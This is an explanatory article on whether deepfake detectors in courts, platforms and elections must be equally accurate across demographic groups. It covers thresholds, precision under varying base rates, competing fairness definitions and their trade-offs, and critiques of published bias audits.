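# Deepfake detection in courts, on platforms and in elections: must detectors be equally accurate for all groups?

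## Deepfake detectors and the two errors they make

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording of a person that AI has made or altered and that looks or sounds genuine. A deepfake detector is a program that scores how likely a recording is to be a deepfake. Journalists, fraud investigators, forensic experts and social media platforms use detectors partly because people are poor at spotting deepfakes themselves. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people's accuracy at telling AI-generated faces from real ones can be close to chance. Detectors also make mistakes, calling some genuine recordings fake and some fakes genuine. Researchers have found that many detectors make these errors more often with some groups of people than with others.

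The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the kind of AI that produces these recordings. It began as a label for sex videos into which pornographers had inserted the faces of celebrities, as the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) recount in *Deep Fakes*. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, now apply it to face swaps, lip-sync edits (which redraw the mouth to fit new words), cloned voices and whole scenes that software generates from a text description. They count a recording as a deepfake if it creates a credible false impression of who did what, when or where, and if AI materially helped to create it. Correcting the colours of a photograph does not count. Their definition also excludes the "cheapfakes" that Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Fit for Purpose?*, which people make with simple splicing or cropping. These can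 mislead just as well, and developers of detectors often overlook them.

### From a recording to a verdict

Developers start with a large collection of recordings labelled genuine or fake. They feed these to a neural network, a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and change the numbers until fakes tend to get high scores and genuine recordings low ones. Earlier detectors, as Jia and colleagues describe them, relied on traces that image generators leave when they enlarge a picture, or on odd blinking and head movements in video. In most current detectors, nobody specifies the clues. These detectors often start from a general-purpose vision model and learn whatever separates the fakes from the genuine recordings. If the fakes in the collection were compressed differently, the network may learn to recognise compression rather than signs of fakery.

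Detection products process new recordings in different ways. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe how their company, BitMind, analyzes videos of people. The software samples about 16 frames, finds the face in each and crops the picture to the face plus a margin. A network then scores short groups of frames between 0 and 1, and the program combines the scores, giving more weight to the more confident ones. A result of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the video is fake, because BitMind does not correct its scores to match true probabilities. Miyachi and Uys found that the scores match those probabilities much less closely after heavy manipulation or recompression, which is roughly what videos undergo as they spread on social media.

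### How the threshold trades one error for the other

To turn a detector's score into a verdict, somebody must pick a threshold, the score above which the detector calls a recording fake. Many tools default to 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly calls fake. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of deepfakes that it correctly calls fake; it misses the rest. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags fewer genuine recordings but misses more deepfakes.

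In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) ran three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from an OpenAI image generator and 2,000 human-made pictures from the photo site Flickr, and counted how many detectors labelled each image fake. As in much of the research on detectors, the images were of all kinds, not only of people. The count is a crude score from zero to three, and the threshold is the number of detectors that must label an image fake for a verdict of fake.

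| Votes needed for "fake" | False positive rate | Detection rate | Precision if half the images are fake | Precision if 1% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 20.7% | 95.7% | 82.2% | about 4% |
| 2 of 3 | 1.7% | 69.5% | 97.7% | about 30% |
| 3 of 3 | 0% | 6.5% | 100% | about 27% to 100% |

Precision is the share of recordings called fake that really are fake. It is the number that most people want when they see a verdict, and it depends on something outside the detector, namely how common fakes are. If *p* is the share of fakes among the recordings, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, then

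precision = *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Jia and colleagues consider a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose it checks 10,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake. It flags 90 of the fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so only 90 of the 189 flagged recordings, about 48%, are fake. If half of the recordings were fake, about 99% of those flagged would be fake.

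The last column of the table applies this formula to Ali's rates. Its bottom cell is a range because zero errors in 2,000 genuine images is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 0.18%, and even that small rate would sharply lower precision where fakes are rare. Which column matters depends on where the detector is used. A platform that scans every upload will process mostly genuine material. The share of fakes may be far higher among recordings already disputed in court, though it is hard to know how much higher.

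Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, shows little about how often a detector makes each of the two errors. Lin and colleagues tested three commercial tools on real-world political videos, most of them fake, and found that a dummy program that called every video fake was more accurate than all three.

Researchers therefore often report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine recording. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUC has the merit of not depending on any threshold, and for anyone who has to act on a verdict that is also its defect. *REALIS* (2026), a study of AI-image detectors, includes one called LASTED with an AUC of 81% on the hardest images. At the default threshold LASTED caught 12% of the fakes, because it gave nearly every image, real or generated, a score below 0.5. A lower threshold would help there.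 It would not help BitMind's video detector, which had an AUC of 82% on deepfakes from social media: when Miyachi and Uys held its false positive rate to 1%, it caught 24% of them. (To their credit, they published this about their own product.)

Vendors balance the two errors very differently. The company Neural Defend gives figures for competing voice detectors at their default thresholds in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). Corsound AI flagged 1% of real speech and missed 23% of AI-generated speech, while Reality Defender flagged 54% of real speech and missed under 4% of AI-generated speech. These figures deserve some suspicion because they come from a rival. If they are roughly right, a buyer who knew only that both products "detect deepfakes" would not know which error each one makes more often.

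A threshold may also not work well on material other than that used to set it. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve detectors on genuine smartphone photographs. They set the threshold of one detector, UnivFD, where its two kinds of error were equally frequent. When they used fakes from an older generator to set it, UnivFD flagged only 0.2% of the phone photographs but caught almost none of the modern fakes. Setting it with a modern mixture of fakes raised the share of the same photographs flagged to 39.1%.

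Genuine recordings also differ from one another. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) reports on video detectors with thresholds that allowed 5% false positives on their own benchmark. Each detector flagged at least 15% of the genuine videos in at least one other public collection. *LADDER* (2026) reports a more extreme case for the lip-sync detector of the same name. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the detector flagged between 35% and 78% of the genuine videos in a multilingual collection, depending on the language. Resetting the threshold with fifty genuine videos from the new source brought the rate below 3%. But in a parallel test on other videos, the reset detector caught only 2% of one type of fake, despite an AUC of 79% on that type.

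Resetting a detector's threshold for a whole collection of footage does not equalize the false positive rate among the people in it. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026) examined 16 detectors on genuine footage of conversations, with thresholds reset for each collection so that the overall false positive rate would be about 5%. People who were not speaking at that moment still drew more false positives than people who were, for all 16 detectors in one collection and for 15 of 16 in each of two others. Speaking is not a demographic trait, but an acceptable overall rate can also be the average of a low rate for one sex or skin tone and a high rate for another.

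### Who each error hurts

A false positive discredits authentic material by labelling it as fake. A woman who films an assault might lose her best evidence because a detector classifies the film as fake, or a platform might label a video of a candidate's real speech as AI-generated. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported a similar case in October. Google's AI detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, but the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

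A miss lets a fabrication pass as real. Celebi, Liu and Karatoprak (2022), in *A Survey of Deep Fake Detection for Trial Courts*, warn of wrongful convictions based on manipulated recordings, and *Deep Fakes* gives the example of a video, released the day before an election, in which a candidate seems to say something inflammatory. Jia and colleagues point out that a recording the detector doesn't flag may still be fake, because it may come from a generator that is new to the detector. A miss is even more harmful if people take the lack of a flag as proof that the recording is real.

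A detector's error can hurt someone other than the person whose face it examines. If a film of an assault shows mainly the attacker, a detector that does badly with faces like his is a problem for his victim.

Deepfakes also do damage by making genuine recordings easier to deny. Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as a deepfake. They argue that when the public knows AI can fake recordings convincingly, a flat denial that would once have sounded absurd becomes plausible, and more so the better people understand deepfakes. Warning people about deepfakes is sensible, but it therefore increases the dividend. A reliable detector could reduce it by giving the recording's defenders some independent support. A false positive increases it, because the liar can then cite a technical finding as well as his own word.

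### What a detector does not do

Deepfake detection is easy to confuse with other technologies that analyse faces. Face recognition compares two faces to judge whether they belong to the same person, and it can correctly match a deepfake of a politician to the politician. Passport offices use morph checks to find photographs that blend two people's faces so that both can travel on one document. Mask checks test whether a live person, rather than a mask or a printed picture, is in front of a camera. These systems do different tasks and fail in different ways, so an error rate for one, overall or for a particular group, is weak evidence of a deepfake detector's accuracy.

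Biometric forensics is the technical examination of recordings of faces, voices or bodies to establish facts for an investigation or a court. Deepfake detection is one of its early tasks. In the seven-phase investigation that Celebi and colleagues lay out, investigators use the detector after collecting and preserving the material and before analysing it to build a timeline of events. A false positive at that point can keep a recording out of the analysis.

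Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed, such as signed metadata or a watermark. Gazis and colleagues distinguish it from detection, which assesses whether a recording looks fake. A provenance check can be very reliable when the record is there, but often it is missing. Ali checked 200 images that people had generated with OpenAI's model and posted on X in the week after its release. None still had its signed metadata, because X strips metadata from uploads, and only 36 carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that OpenAI seems to have switched on partway through that week. None of the 200 human-made pictures used for comparison triggered the SynthID detector. Watermark checks can still be wrong, since the Google tool that erred in Full Fact's investigation was a SynthID detector. Many generators also add no mark, which leaves detectors as the fallback for recordings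 whose history nobody can trace.

A detector's result on such recordings can have consequences in courts, on platforms and in elections. In a US federal court, the party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims, and a detector's result may become part of the argument over whether it is. Platforms can use detectors to help decide which posts to label or take down, often before any person has looked at them. In an election, a result on a candidate's video may arrive too close to the vote for anyone to correct it. These uses raise the question of whether detectors must be equally accurate for all groups of people and, since detectors can go wrong in two ways, which kind of accuracy should be equal.

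## What it means for a detector to treat groups equally

Researchers can choose from at least six definitions of equal treatment, and a detector can satisfy one while badly violating another. Most definitions require only three numbers per group: the share of fakes among the group's recordings (*p*), the detection rate (*D*) and the false positive rate (*F*). A recording belongs to the group of the person it shows.

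| Definition | What it requires | Harm if the detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share flagged, *pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*, is the same in every group | One group's recordings come under suspicion more often |
| Equal false positive rates | *F* is the same in every group | One group more often sees its genuine recordings discredited |
| Equalised odds | *F* and *D* are each the same in every group | As above, or fakes of one group slip through more often |
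| Equal overall accuracy | *pD* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) is the same in every group | One group gets more wrong verdicts, of either kind |
| Equal precision | *pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*) is the same in every group | A verdict of "fake" deserves less trust for one group |
| Per-group floor | In every group, *F* is at or below a set maximum and *D* at or above a set minimum | Some group gets a detector too poor to rely on |

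Demographic parity does not depend on whether the flagged recordings are fake. Chouldechova (2017) calls it statistical parity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. She thinks it suits hiring or university admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for tools that predict crime. It is no easier to justify for detectors, because if fakes make up a larger share of women's recordings than of men's, a perfect detector will flag a larger share of women's recordings and so violate demographic parity.

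Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalised odds as an alternative in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Write *Y* = 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine recording, *Ŷ* = 1 for a verdict of "fake", and *A* for the group. The condition is then

Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

With *y* = 0 this makes the false positive rates equal, and with *y* = 1 the detection rates. A perfect detector always passes.

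Some researchers care mainly about false positives. *FairReL* (2026) adds up how far each group's false positive rate lies from the overall rate, on the grounds that genuine faces vastly outnumber fakes in real use and that flagging a genuine face is the harmful error. This is reasonable for a platform that scans ordinary uploads. It is much less reasonable for a woman whose face has been put into a sex video, because she is harmed when the detector misses the fake. A detector that caught 95% of the fakes of men and 50% of the fakes of women could still have equal false positive rates for the two groups.

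Few detectors satisfy equalised odds exactly, so researchers measure the distance from it. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of two spreads:

max(highest *D* − lowest *D*, highest *F* − lowest *F*).

Many papers also report a summed version, and its definition is slippery. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, define it as the two spreads added together. The same team, in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), instead adds up every group's distance from the average. Both papers print the same figure for a detector called Xception across six groups: 24.3 points, with an equalised-odds gap of 10.5. Two spreads of at most 10.5 cannot add up to 24.3, so the formula in *FYC* cannot have produced that figure. (With only two groups the formulas agree, which may be how the slip survived.)

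None of the six definitions takes account of people off screen, like the victim whose film shows mainly her attacker.

### Equal error rates, unequal verdicts

A detector can treat groups equally by one definition and unequally by another. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% in both of two groups, but deepfakers target group B more, so a larger share of that group's clips are fake. A flagged clip is then more likely to be fake if it shows someone from group B, even though the detector's error rates are the same for both groups.

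| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recordings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes | 100 | 300 |
| Genuine recordings flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Share of all recordings flagged | 13% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Precision | 64% | 84% |
| Share of fakes among unflagged recordings | 1.0% | 3.1% |

Equalised odds holds exactly and overall accuracy is nearly equal, but a flag on a recording from group A is wrong 36% of the time, against 16% for group B. Someone from group A whose genuine video has been flagged could fairly argue that a judge should give that flag less weight than a flag on a recording from group B. People in group B also have grounds for complaint, because the detector flags their recordings about twice as often, and a recording of theirs that it passes is three times as likely to be fake.

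The vendor could try to make precision equal. Chouldechova's paper has a formula for what that would take. In the notation used here, it is

*F* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × *D*.

The first bracket is the number of fakes per genuine recording, which is 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B. If precision and the detection rate are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in group B has to be three times the rate in group A. The vendor could lower group A's rate to 1.7%, which would take a better detector. Or it could make the detector worse for group B by letting that group's rate rise to 15%, which would discredit 150 genuine recordings instead of 50.

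### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova derived her formula to settle an argument about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that precision was the same for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the shares differ that much, equal precision means that the false positive rates, the miss rates or both must differ.

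Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone picks a threshold. They consider three conditions. First, scores should match true probabilities within each group, so that 70% of the recordings scored 0.7 are fake. Second, genuine recordings should get the same average score in every group. Third, fake recordings should also get the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if the same share of recordings is fake in every group or the detector is perfect.

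The invented groups show why. Let *x* be the average score of genuine recordings and *y* that of fakes, the same in both groups. If scores match probabilities, the scores in each group must add up to its number of fakes. For group A, 1,000*x* + 100*y* = 100, or *x* = 0.1(1 − *y*). For group B, 1,000*x* + 300*y* = 300, or *x* = 0.3(1 − *y*). Both equations hold only if *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means the detector never errs. Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove that if a detector nearly meets all three conditions, either it is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal shares of fakes.

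When fakes are rare, even a nearly perfect detector can be much less precise for one group than for another. Suppose a detector catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings in both groups. If 1% of one group's recordings and 3% of the other's are fake, precision (the share of flagged recordings that are fake) is 50% in the first group and 75% in the second. A platform that scans for sexual deepfakes may well face differences of this kind between women and men.

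Deepfake detection differs from COMPAS in two ways. A defendant's record reflects, however imperfectly, what he did, whereas a high share of fakes in a group results from what other people did to it. The share of fakes also varies between platforms and courtrooms and is usually unknown, so precision measured on a research collection is a poor guide to precision elsewhere. Error rates can also shift on new material, but they do not depend directly on the share of fakes.

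That makes equalised odds the more practical test. Precision matters too, and although the theorems rule out making every measure equal at once, a vendor can still publish both error rates for each group and let users work out the precision under a plausible range of assumptions about the share of fakes.

### The competition that useless detectors won

A competition at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, exposed a weakness in equalised odds that is unrelated to shares of fakes. Under the plan Hu, Wang and colleagues describe in *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, teams would train detectors on AI-Face, a collection of 1,245,660 fake faces from 37 generation methods and 400,885 genuine ones. Automated tools had estimated each person's gender and skin tone, and the organisers combined two genders with light, medium and dark skin to make six groups. They would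 average each detector's ranks on four metrics: the demographic parity gap, the equalised-odds gap, its summed version and the gap in overall accuracy.

These metrics were always likely to disagree. *FYC* reprints results for twelve existing detectors on AI-Face, and a different one is fairest on each metric across the six groups (bold marks the smallest gap among all twelve, and every figure is in percentage points except the last column, which is in per cent):

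| Detector | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Summed version | Accuracy gap | Overall false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | **8.6** | 17.6 | 25.1 | 8.5 | 20.1 |
| UnivFD | 14.0 | **6.1** | 20.3 | 6.3 | 18.6 |
| PG-FDD | 14.7 | 9.6 | **18.3** | 3.1 | 11.0 |
| SPSL | 13.3 | 10.4 | 21.7 | **2.5** | 13.7 |

EfficientNet-B4 scored best on demographic parity but had the highest false positive rate and the largest accuracy gap of the twelve detectors. Demographic parity is a poor target on this collection. A detector that Ezeakunne and colleagues had adjusted was right 99% of the time and still had a parity gap of 12 points, presumably because the groups' shares of fakes differ by about that much. A detector that accurate could close the gap only by making more mistakes.

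*The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the journal paper on the results, reports that more than 64 teams registered and 11 beat the baseline. It also warns of "trivial solutions under fixed thresholds". A press release about the paper, TranSpread's *Fairness or folly?* (2026), states more bluntly that the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores by calling every image fake. Their accuracy was 50% and their false positive rate 100%.

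A detector that flags every recording as fake has a parity gap of zero. It also satisfies equalised odds, because its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100% for every group. Its accuracy is equal across groups if they have equal shares of fakes. A detector that flags nothing would do just as well on these measures, and a coin toss would do almost as well.

The organisers had planned to admit only detectors that beat the baseline on a measure such as AUC. But AUC ignores the threshold, which the competition fixed at 0.5, so this rule could admit a detector that calls every face fake. For example, a detector that scores every genuine face at 0.6 and every fake at 0.9 would do this with a perfect AUC. Something like this probably happened. TranSpread reports that the top-ranked team used "max aggregation" over altered copies of each image. If that means keeping the highest score,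 it would have pushed scores up.

Accuracy would not have been a safeguard with the originally planned test images either. The plan had about 208,900 fakes and 9,500 genuine pictures from real incidents, so a detector that called every image fake would have been right 96% of the time. The reported accuracy of 50% suggests that the final test had equal numbers of fake and genuine images.

According to the journal paper's abstract, the top-ranked team achieved "strong fairness improvements" through careful data selection, a combination of networks and the altered copies. If that team's detector labelled every image fake, its fairness scores are not evidence that these methods made it fairer. The methods may be good, but evidence of that would have to come from a test that a useless detector could fail.

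Training can go wrong in the same way. In a small-scale experiment in *Intersectional Invariant Learning*, a detector trained with a penalty for unequal false positive rates, but without the step that normally stabilised training, learned to call every image fake.

### Scores that reward accuracy as well

One remedy is to combine fairness and accuracy in a single score. FRCSyn, a face recognition competition, ranks some entries by their average accuracy across groups minus the standard deviation between groups. A detector that labeled everything fake would score 50 on a balanced test, and almost any working detector would beat it. But in a single score, good results for most groups can outweigh a bad result for one. A detector that is 98% accurate in five groups and 74% accurate in the sixth would score about 85, higher than a detector that is 84% accurate in all six.

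*Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) uses a score that starts from AUC and penalises differences between each group's AUC and the overall AUC. This lowers the score of detectors that rank one group's recordings badly. It would not penalise a detector that ranks images well but puts them all above the threshold, a trick that may have won the NeurIPS competition. TranSpread reports that the organisers now favour asking teams for several combinations of fairness and accuracy, so that readers can see the trade-off. That is more informative, but somebody still has to decide which combinations are acceptable.

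A per-group floor states explicitly how accurate a detector must be in every group, so good results in one group cannot make up for bad results in another. For example, the rule might require a false positive rate of at most 5% and a detection rate of at least 80% in every group. A detector that calls everything fake, calls nothing fake, or decides by coin toss would fail.

If a detector misses the floor only for dark-skinned women, its owner has two unattractive options: withdraw it for everyone, or refuse to give verdicts on dark-skinned women, which leaves them with no tool to back up their genuine recordings. A floor also permits any inequality above it. False positive rates of 0.1% and 4.9% would both pass the rule above, although the detector would flag genuine recordings of one group 49 times as often as those of the other. Combining a floor with some limit on the gap therefore makes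 sense.

### Levelling down

A limit on the gap between groups creates a temptation to do worse by the better-off group, because that is often the easiest way to close the gap. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from political philosophy. They object to losses that help nobody and only make two numbers match, but accept that some losses for the better-off group allow gains elsewhere. In cancer screening, levelling down could mean missing more tumours in one group without finding any more in another.

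Demographic parity could lead to this in the invented example. To flag only 13% of group B's recordings without changing the false positive rate, the detector would have to miss about 185 of the group's 300 fakes instead of 30, with no benefit to group A.

Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to measurement. Researchers who record only the differences between groups can improve only those differences, so they act as if equality were the only value at stake. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "strict egalitarianism by default". They argue that levelling down harms people needlessly, stigmatises the groups it is meant to help and is unjust under most theories of justice. They propose "minimum rate constraints" instead, where developers choose the rate that matters, set a minimum for every group and raise the rate wherever it is too low.

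Equal error rates can matter when people compete, even if both groups' rates meet the minimum standard. Suppose two people film the same fight and a court runs both films through a detector. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings from the first person's group and 5% from the second's, the first person has an advantage. Raising the lower rate to 5% would remove that advantage, but it would also make the court more likely to reject a genuine film. This seems no better than using the detector with caution, or not at all.

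Levelling down is also harder to recognise in real detectors than in theory, because moving the threshold changes both error rates. If a vendor lowers group A's threshold until its false positive rate rises to match group B's, the detector will also catch more fakes of group A. This closes the gap in false positives but may open one in detection. Whether group A is worse off depends on which error hurts its members more.

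In *FYC*, Ezeakunne and colleagues check for levelling down by testing whether overall accuracy falls after their adjustment. It rises for all four detectors they tried, which is reassuring about the detectors as a whole but much less so about small groups. In AI-Face's training images, medium-skinned women outnumber light-skinned men by more than 100 to 1, and light-skinned men make up roughly 0.4% of the total. If the test images have a similar mix, the detector could get every light-skinned man wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy. The check should therefore compare accuracy before and after the adjustment for each group.

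### How finely to divide people

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can hide a gap. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of genuine recordings of light-skinned men and dark-skinned women, but 8% of genuine recordings of light-skinned women and dark-skinned men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 5% for men, women, light-skinned people and dark-skinned people, so there is no gap by gender or by skin tone. This is why researchers also compare intersectional groups, which combine traits. The equalised-odds gap of EfficientNet-B4 on AI-Face is 5.4 points by gender and 8.3 points by skin tone, but 17.6 points across the six combined groups.

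Finer groups contain fewer people, however, so the gap between the best and worst group is very sensitive to chance. In *Fair Talking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of talking-head videos with 48 groups by gender, age and race. A tenth of its 2,964 genuine videos are for testing, which leaves about six per group. One false positive in a group of six is a rate of 17%. If a detector had the same underlying false positive rate of 5% in all 48 groups, some groups would almost certainly show no false positives and others at least one, so the measured gap would be 17 points or more.

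When Wu and colleagues trained a detector called TALL on demographically balanced data, its equalised-odds gap fell from 22.22% to 11.11%. Those figures are two-ninths and one-ninth, so the improvement could reflect a changed result for just one video in a group of nine. Wu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, as anyone reporting on so many groups should. A gap across 48 groups is not comparable with a gap across two, because chance alone produces larger gaps when there are more groups.

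### Differences, ratios and averages

The standard gaps are differences between groups' rates, so they don't show how many times higher one group's rate is than another's. False positive rates of 1% and 3% are two points apart, and so are rates of 20% and 22%. But in the first case people in one group are three times as likely to have a genuine recording discredited, and in the second only 1.1 times. The equalised-odds gap also leaves out information, because it takes the difference in detection rates and the difference in false positive rates and keeps only the larger. If detection rates are 88% and 93% and false positive rates are 0.1% and 2%, the gap is five points, and it would still be five points if the false positive rates were identical.

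Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Racial Bias in Fair Forgery Detection*, raise a similar objection about accuracy. They argue that a racial gap of 10 points is much more unfair when a detector gets 20% of the images right than when it gets 80% right. They therefore divide the gap by the accuracy, which gives 0.5 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. This correction works for inaccurate detectors but changes little for false positives, because accuracy on genuine recordings is often close to 100%. The ratio of the error rates is more informative there, though it is unreliable when errors are rare. If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand recordings from one group and three in a thousand from another, the threefold difference could easily be luck. Publishing the error rates and the number of recordings lets readers calculate either measure.

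Averages over different kinds of fake can also mislead. Liu and colleagues made fakes with 11 methods from photographs of about 3,000 people in each of four racial groups. In one of their illustrations, a detector's accuracy gap between groups is 20 points on fakes from one method and 22 points on fakes from another. The detector does better with white faces than Asian ones on the first method, and the reverse on the second. Averaging its accuracy across the two methods before comparing the groups shrinks the gap to 13.5 points, because the biases partly cancel. They recommend calculating the gap for each method separately, then averaging the gaps.

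The pooled figure accurately describes the overall risk to each group if both methods are equally common and stay so. But deepfakers change their tools, and a scam or smear campaign may use only one method. If someone fakes an Asian woman's face with the first method, the detector's better record on the second doesn't help her.

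## How much error rates differ between groups

In published tests, gaps between groups range from less than one percentage point to more than 40, even among detectors with similar overall scores. Some of this variation is real, but some comes from the choice of metric, from software that guesses people's race or sex, or from groups so small that one or two videos can shift the result. Researchers also disagree about which groups fare worst.

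### An early audit

Trinh and Liu, in *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021), tested five versions of three detectors: MesoInception4, Xception and Face X-Ray. Their genuine images were photographs of people from four racial groups, which they call Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. They made the fakes by blending pairs of faces of the same race and gender.

The largest gap in overall error rate between subgroups was 10.7 points, from a version of Xception that misclassified 31.3% of the images of white women and 20.6% of the images of African women. The separate rates for the two kinds of error, real images flagged as fake and fakes passed as real, don't support reading this gap as a bias against white women.

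| Xception's results | White women | African women |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 27.2% | 40.3% |
| Detection rate | 67.1% | 81.2% |
| Precision | 86.1% | 95.7% |
| Share of fakes among the test images | about 72% | about 92% |
| Overall error rate | 31.3% | 20.6% |
| Overall error rate if half the images were fake | 30.1% | 29.6% |

The shares of fakes are not in the paper's results, but they follow from the formula for precision. Rearranged, it gives the number of fakes per genuine image:

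*p* / (1 − *p*) = [precision / (1 − precision)] × *F* / *D*.

There were about 2.5 fake images for every genuine one among white women, and about 11 among African women. Xception was more likely to label African women's faces fake, whether they were or not. Because about nine in ten images of African women were fake, this tendency produced a low overall error rate for them. If both groups had equal numbers of genuine and fake images, the 10.7-point gap in overall error rates would shrink to about half a point, but the difference in false positive rates would still be 13 points.

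Another version of Xception, which Trinh and Liu trained on blended images, had nearly equal overall error rates for men (9.8%) and women (9.9%). But it wrongly flagged 14.0% of genuine images of women as fake, compared with 7.7% of those of men. When the groups were divided by race as well as sex, this rate was highest for Asian women (22.4%) and lowest for white men (6.8%). The detector was most likely to miss fakes of African men, catching 84.6% of them.

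### The AI-Face benchmark

Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Face*, ran a much larger test on the collection later used for the NeurIPS competition. They trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. Every detector had an AUC between 97.8% and 99.2%. The equalised-odds gaps, in percentage points, were far less uniform:

| Groups compared | Smallest gap | Median of the 12 detectors | Largest gap |
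|---|---|---|---|
| Two genders | 3.2 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Skin tones | 2.6 | 8.6 | 19.9 |
| Six combinations of gender and skin tone | 6.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| Five age groups | 5.4 | 26.2 | 47.5 |

UnivFD had the smallest skin-tone gap, but it was an outlier. The other 11 detectors had gaps of at least 6.3 points. Age gaps were usually much larger, although researchers in this field study age less than race or gender. UCF had the largest age gap, at 47.5 points. DAW-FDD, which its developers designed to be fair, had one of 45.5 points.

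The gaps also depended on how the fakes were made. Lin and colleagues found that most detectors showed the largest bias on faces generated by diffusion models, which many current image tools use.

It is much less clear which groups these gaps hurt. Lin and colleagues report that the detectors had higher false positive rates for people with lighter skin and for women, meaning they more often flagged these groups' genuine faces as fake. Ezeakunne and colleagues ran ten of the same trained detectors on the same test images and report the opposite for skin tone. In their results, dark-skinned men and women had the highest false positive rates, up to 33.0% for EfficientNet-B4 and 22.8% for DAG-FDD.

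The two accounts cannot both be right. Ezeakunne and colleagues checked their overall results against the published ones and found only rounding differences, so the detectors probably did not change. But their own figures are also inconsistent. They report that EfficientNet-B4's false positive rates span 24.1 points across the six groups, yet they put its equalised-odds gap across the same groups at 17.6 points. By definition, the gap cannot be smaller than that spread. One of the teams may have mixed up its group labels, or the per-group chart may come from a different calculation. Until somebody publishes the underlying counts, AI-Face is good evidence that error rates differ by skin tone, but it cannot reliably show which skin tones are worse off.

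Ezeakunne and colleagues also looked separately at four older collections that supplied some of AI-Face's images, and the gaps were often very large. Xception's gap across the six groups was 10.5 points on AI-Face as a whole but 87.5 points on the images from Celeb-DF, even though its AUC on those images was 93%.

That second figure deserves little weight. Five of the ten older detectors had gaps on Celeb-DF of exactly 12.5, 37.5 or 87.5 points (1/8, 3/8 and 7/8). The most likely explanation is that the worst group contained only about eight images of the relevant kind, genuine or fake. The large gaps on single collections may be partly real, but they are not reliable estimates of the risk that a typical person in some group faces.

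### Tests on talking-head videos

AI-Face consists of still images. Three newer collections contain talking-head videos, in which a person faces the camera and speaks, as in a video call or a political address.

*TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 81.6% for African American faces, 87.2% for Indian faces, 87.6% for white faces and 88.9% for Asian faces. Accuracy for women and men differed by less than one percentage point. By age, it ranged from 80% for people aged 70 and over to 95% for infants. Xiong and colleagues call the differences by race and age notable.

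The audit doesn't give the group sizes, which were probably small. Its accuracy figure for African American faces, 81.58%, equals 31 out of 38, and the figure for people in their sixties, 94.12%, equals 16 out of 17. Most of the other percentages also match fractions of small numbers. If there were only 38 videos of African Americans, the shortfall compared with white faces amounts to about two videos, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 91%. The audit also doesn't separate false positives from missed fakes. It is a reason to run a proper test, but it can't show that detectors do worse with Black faces.

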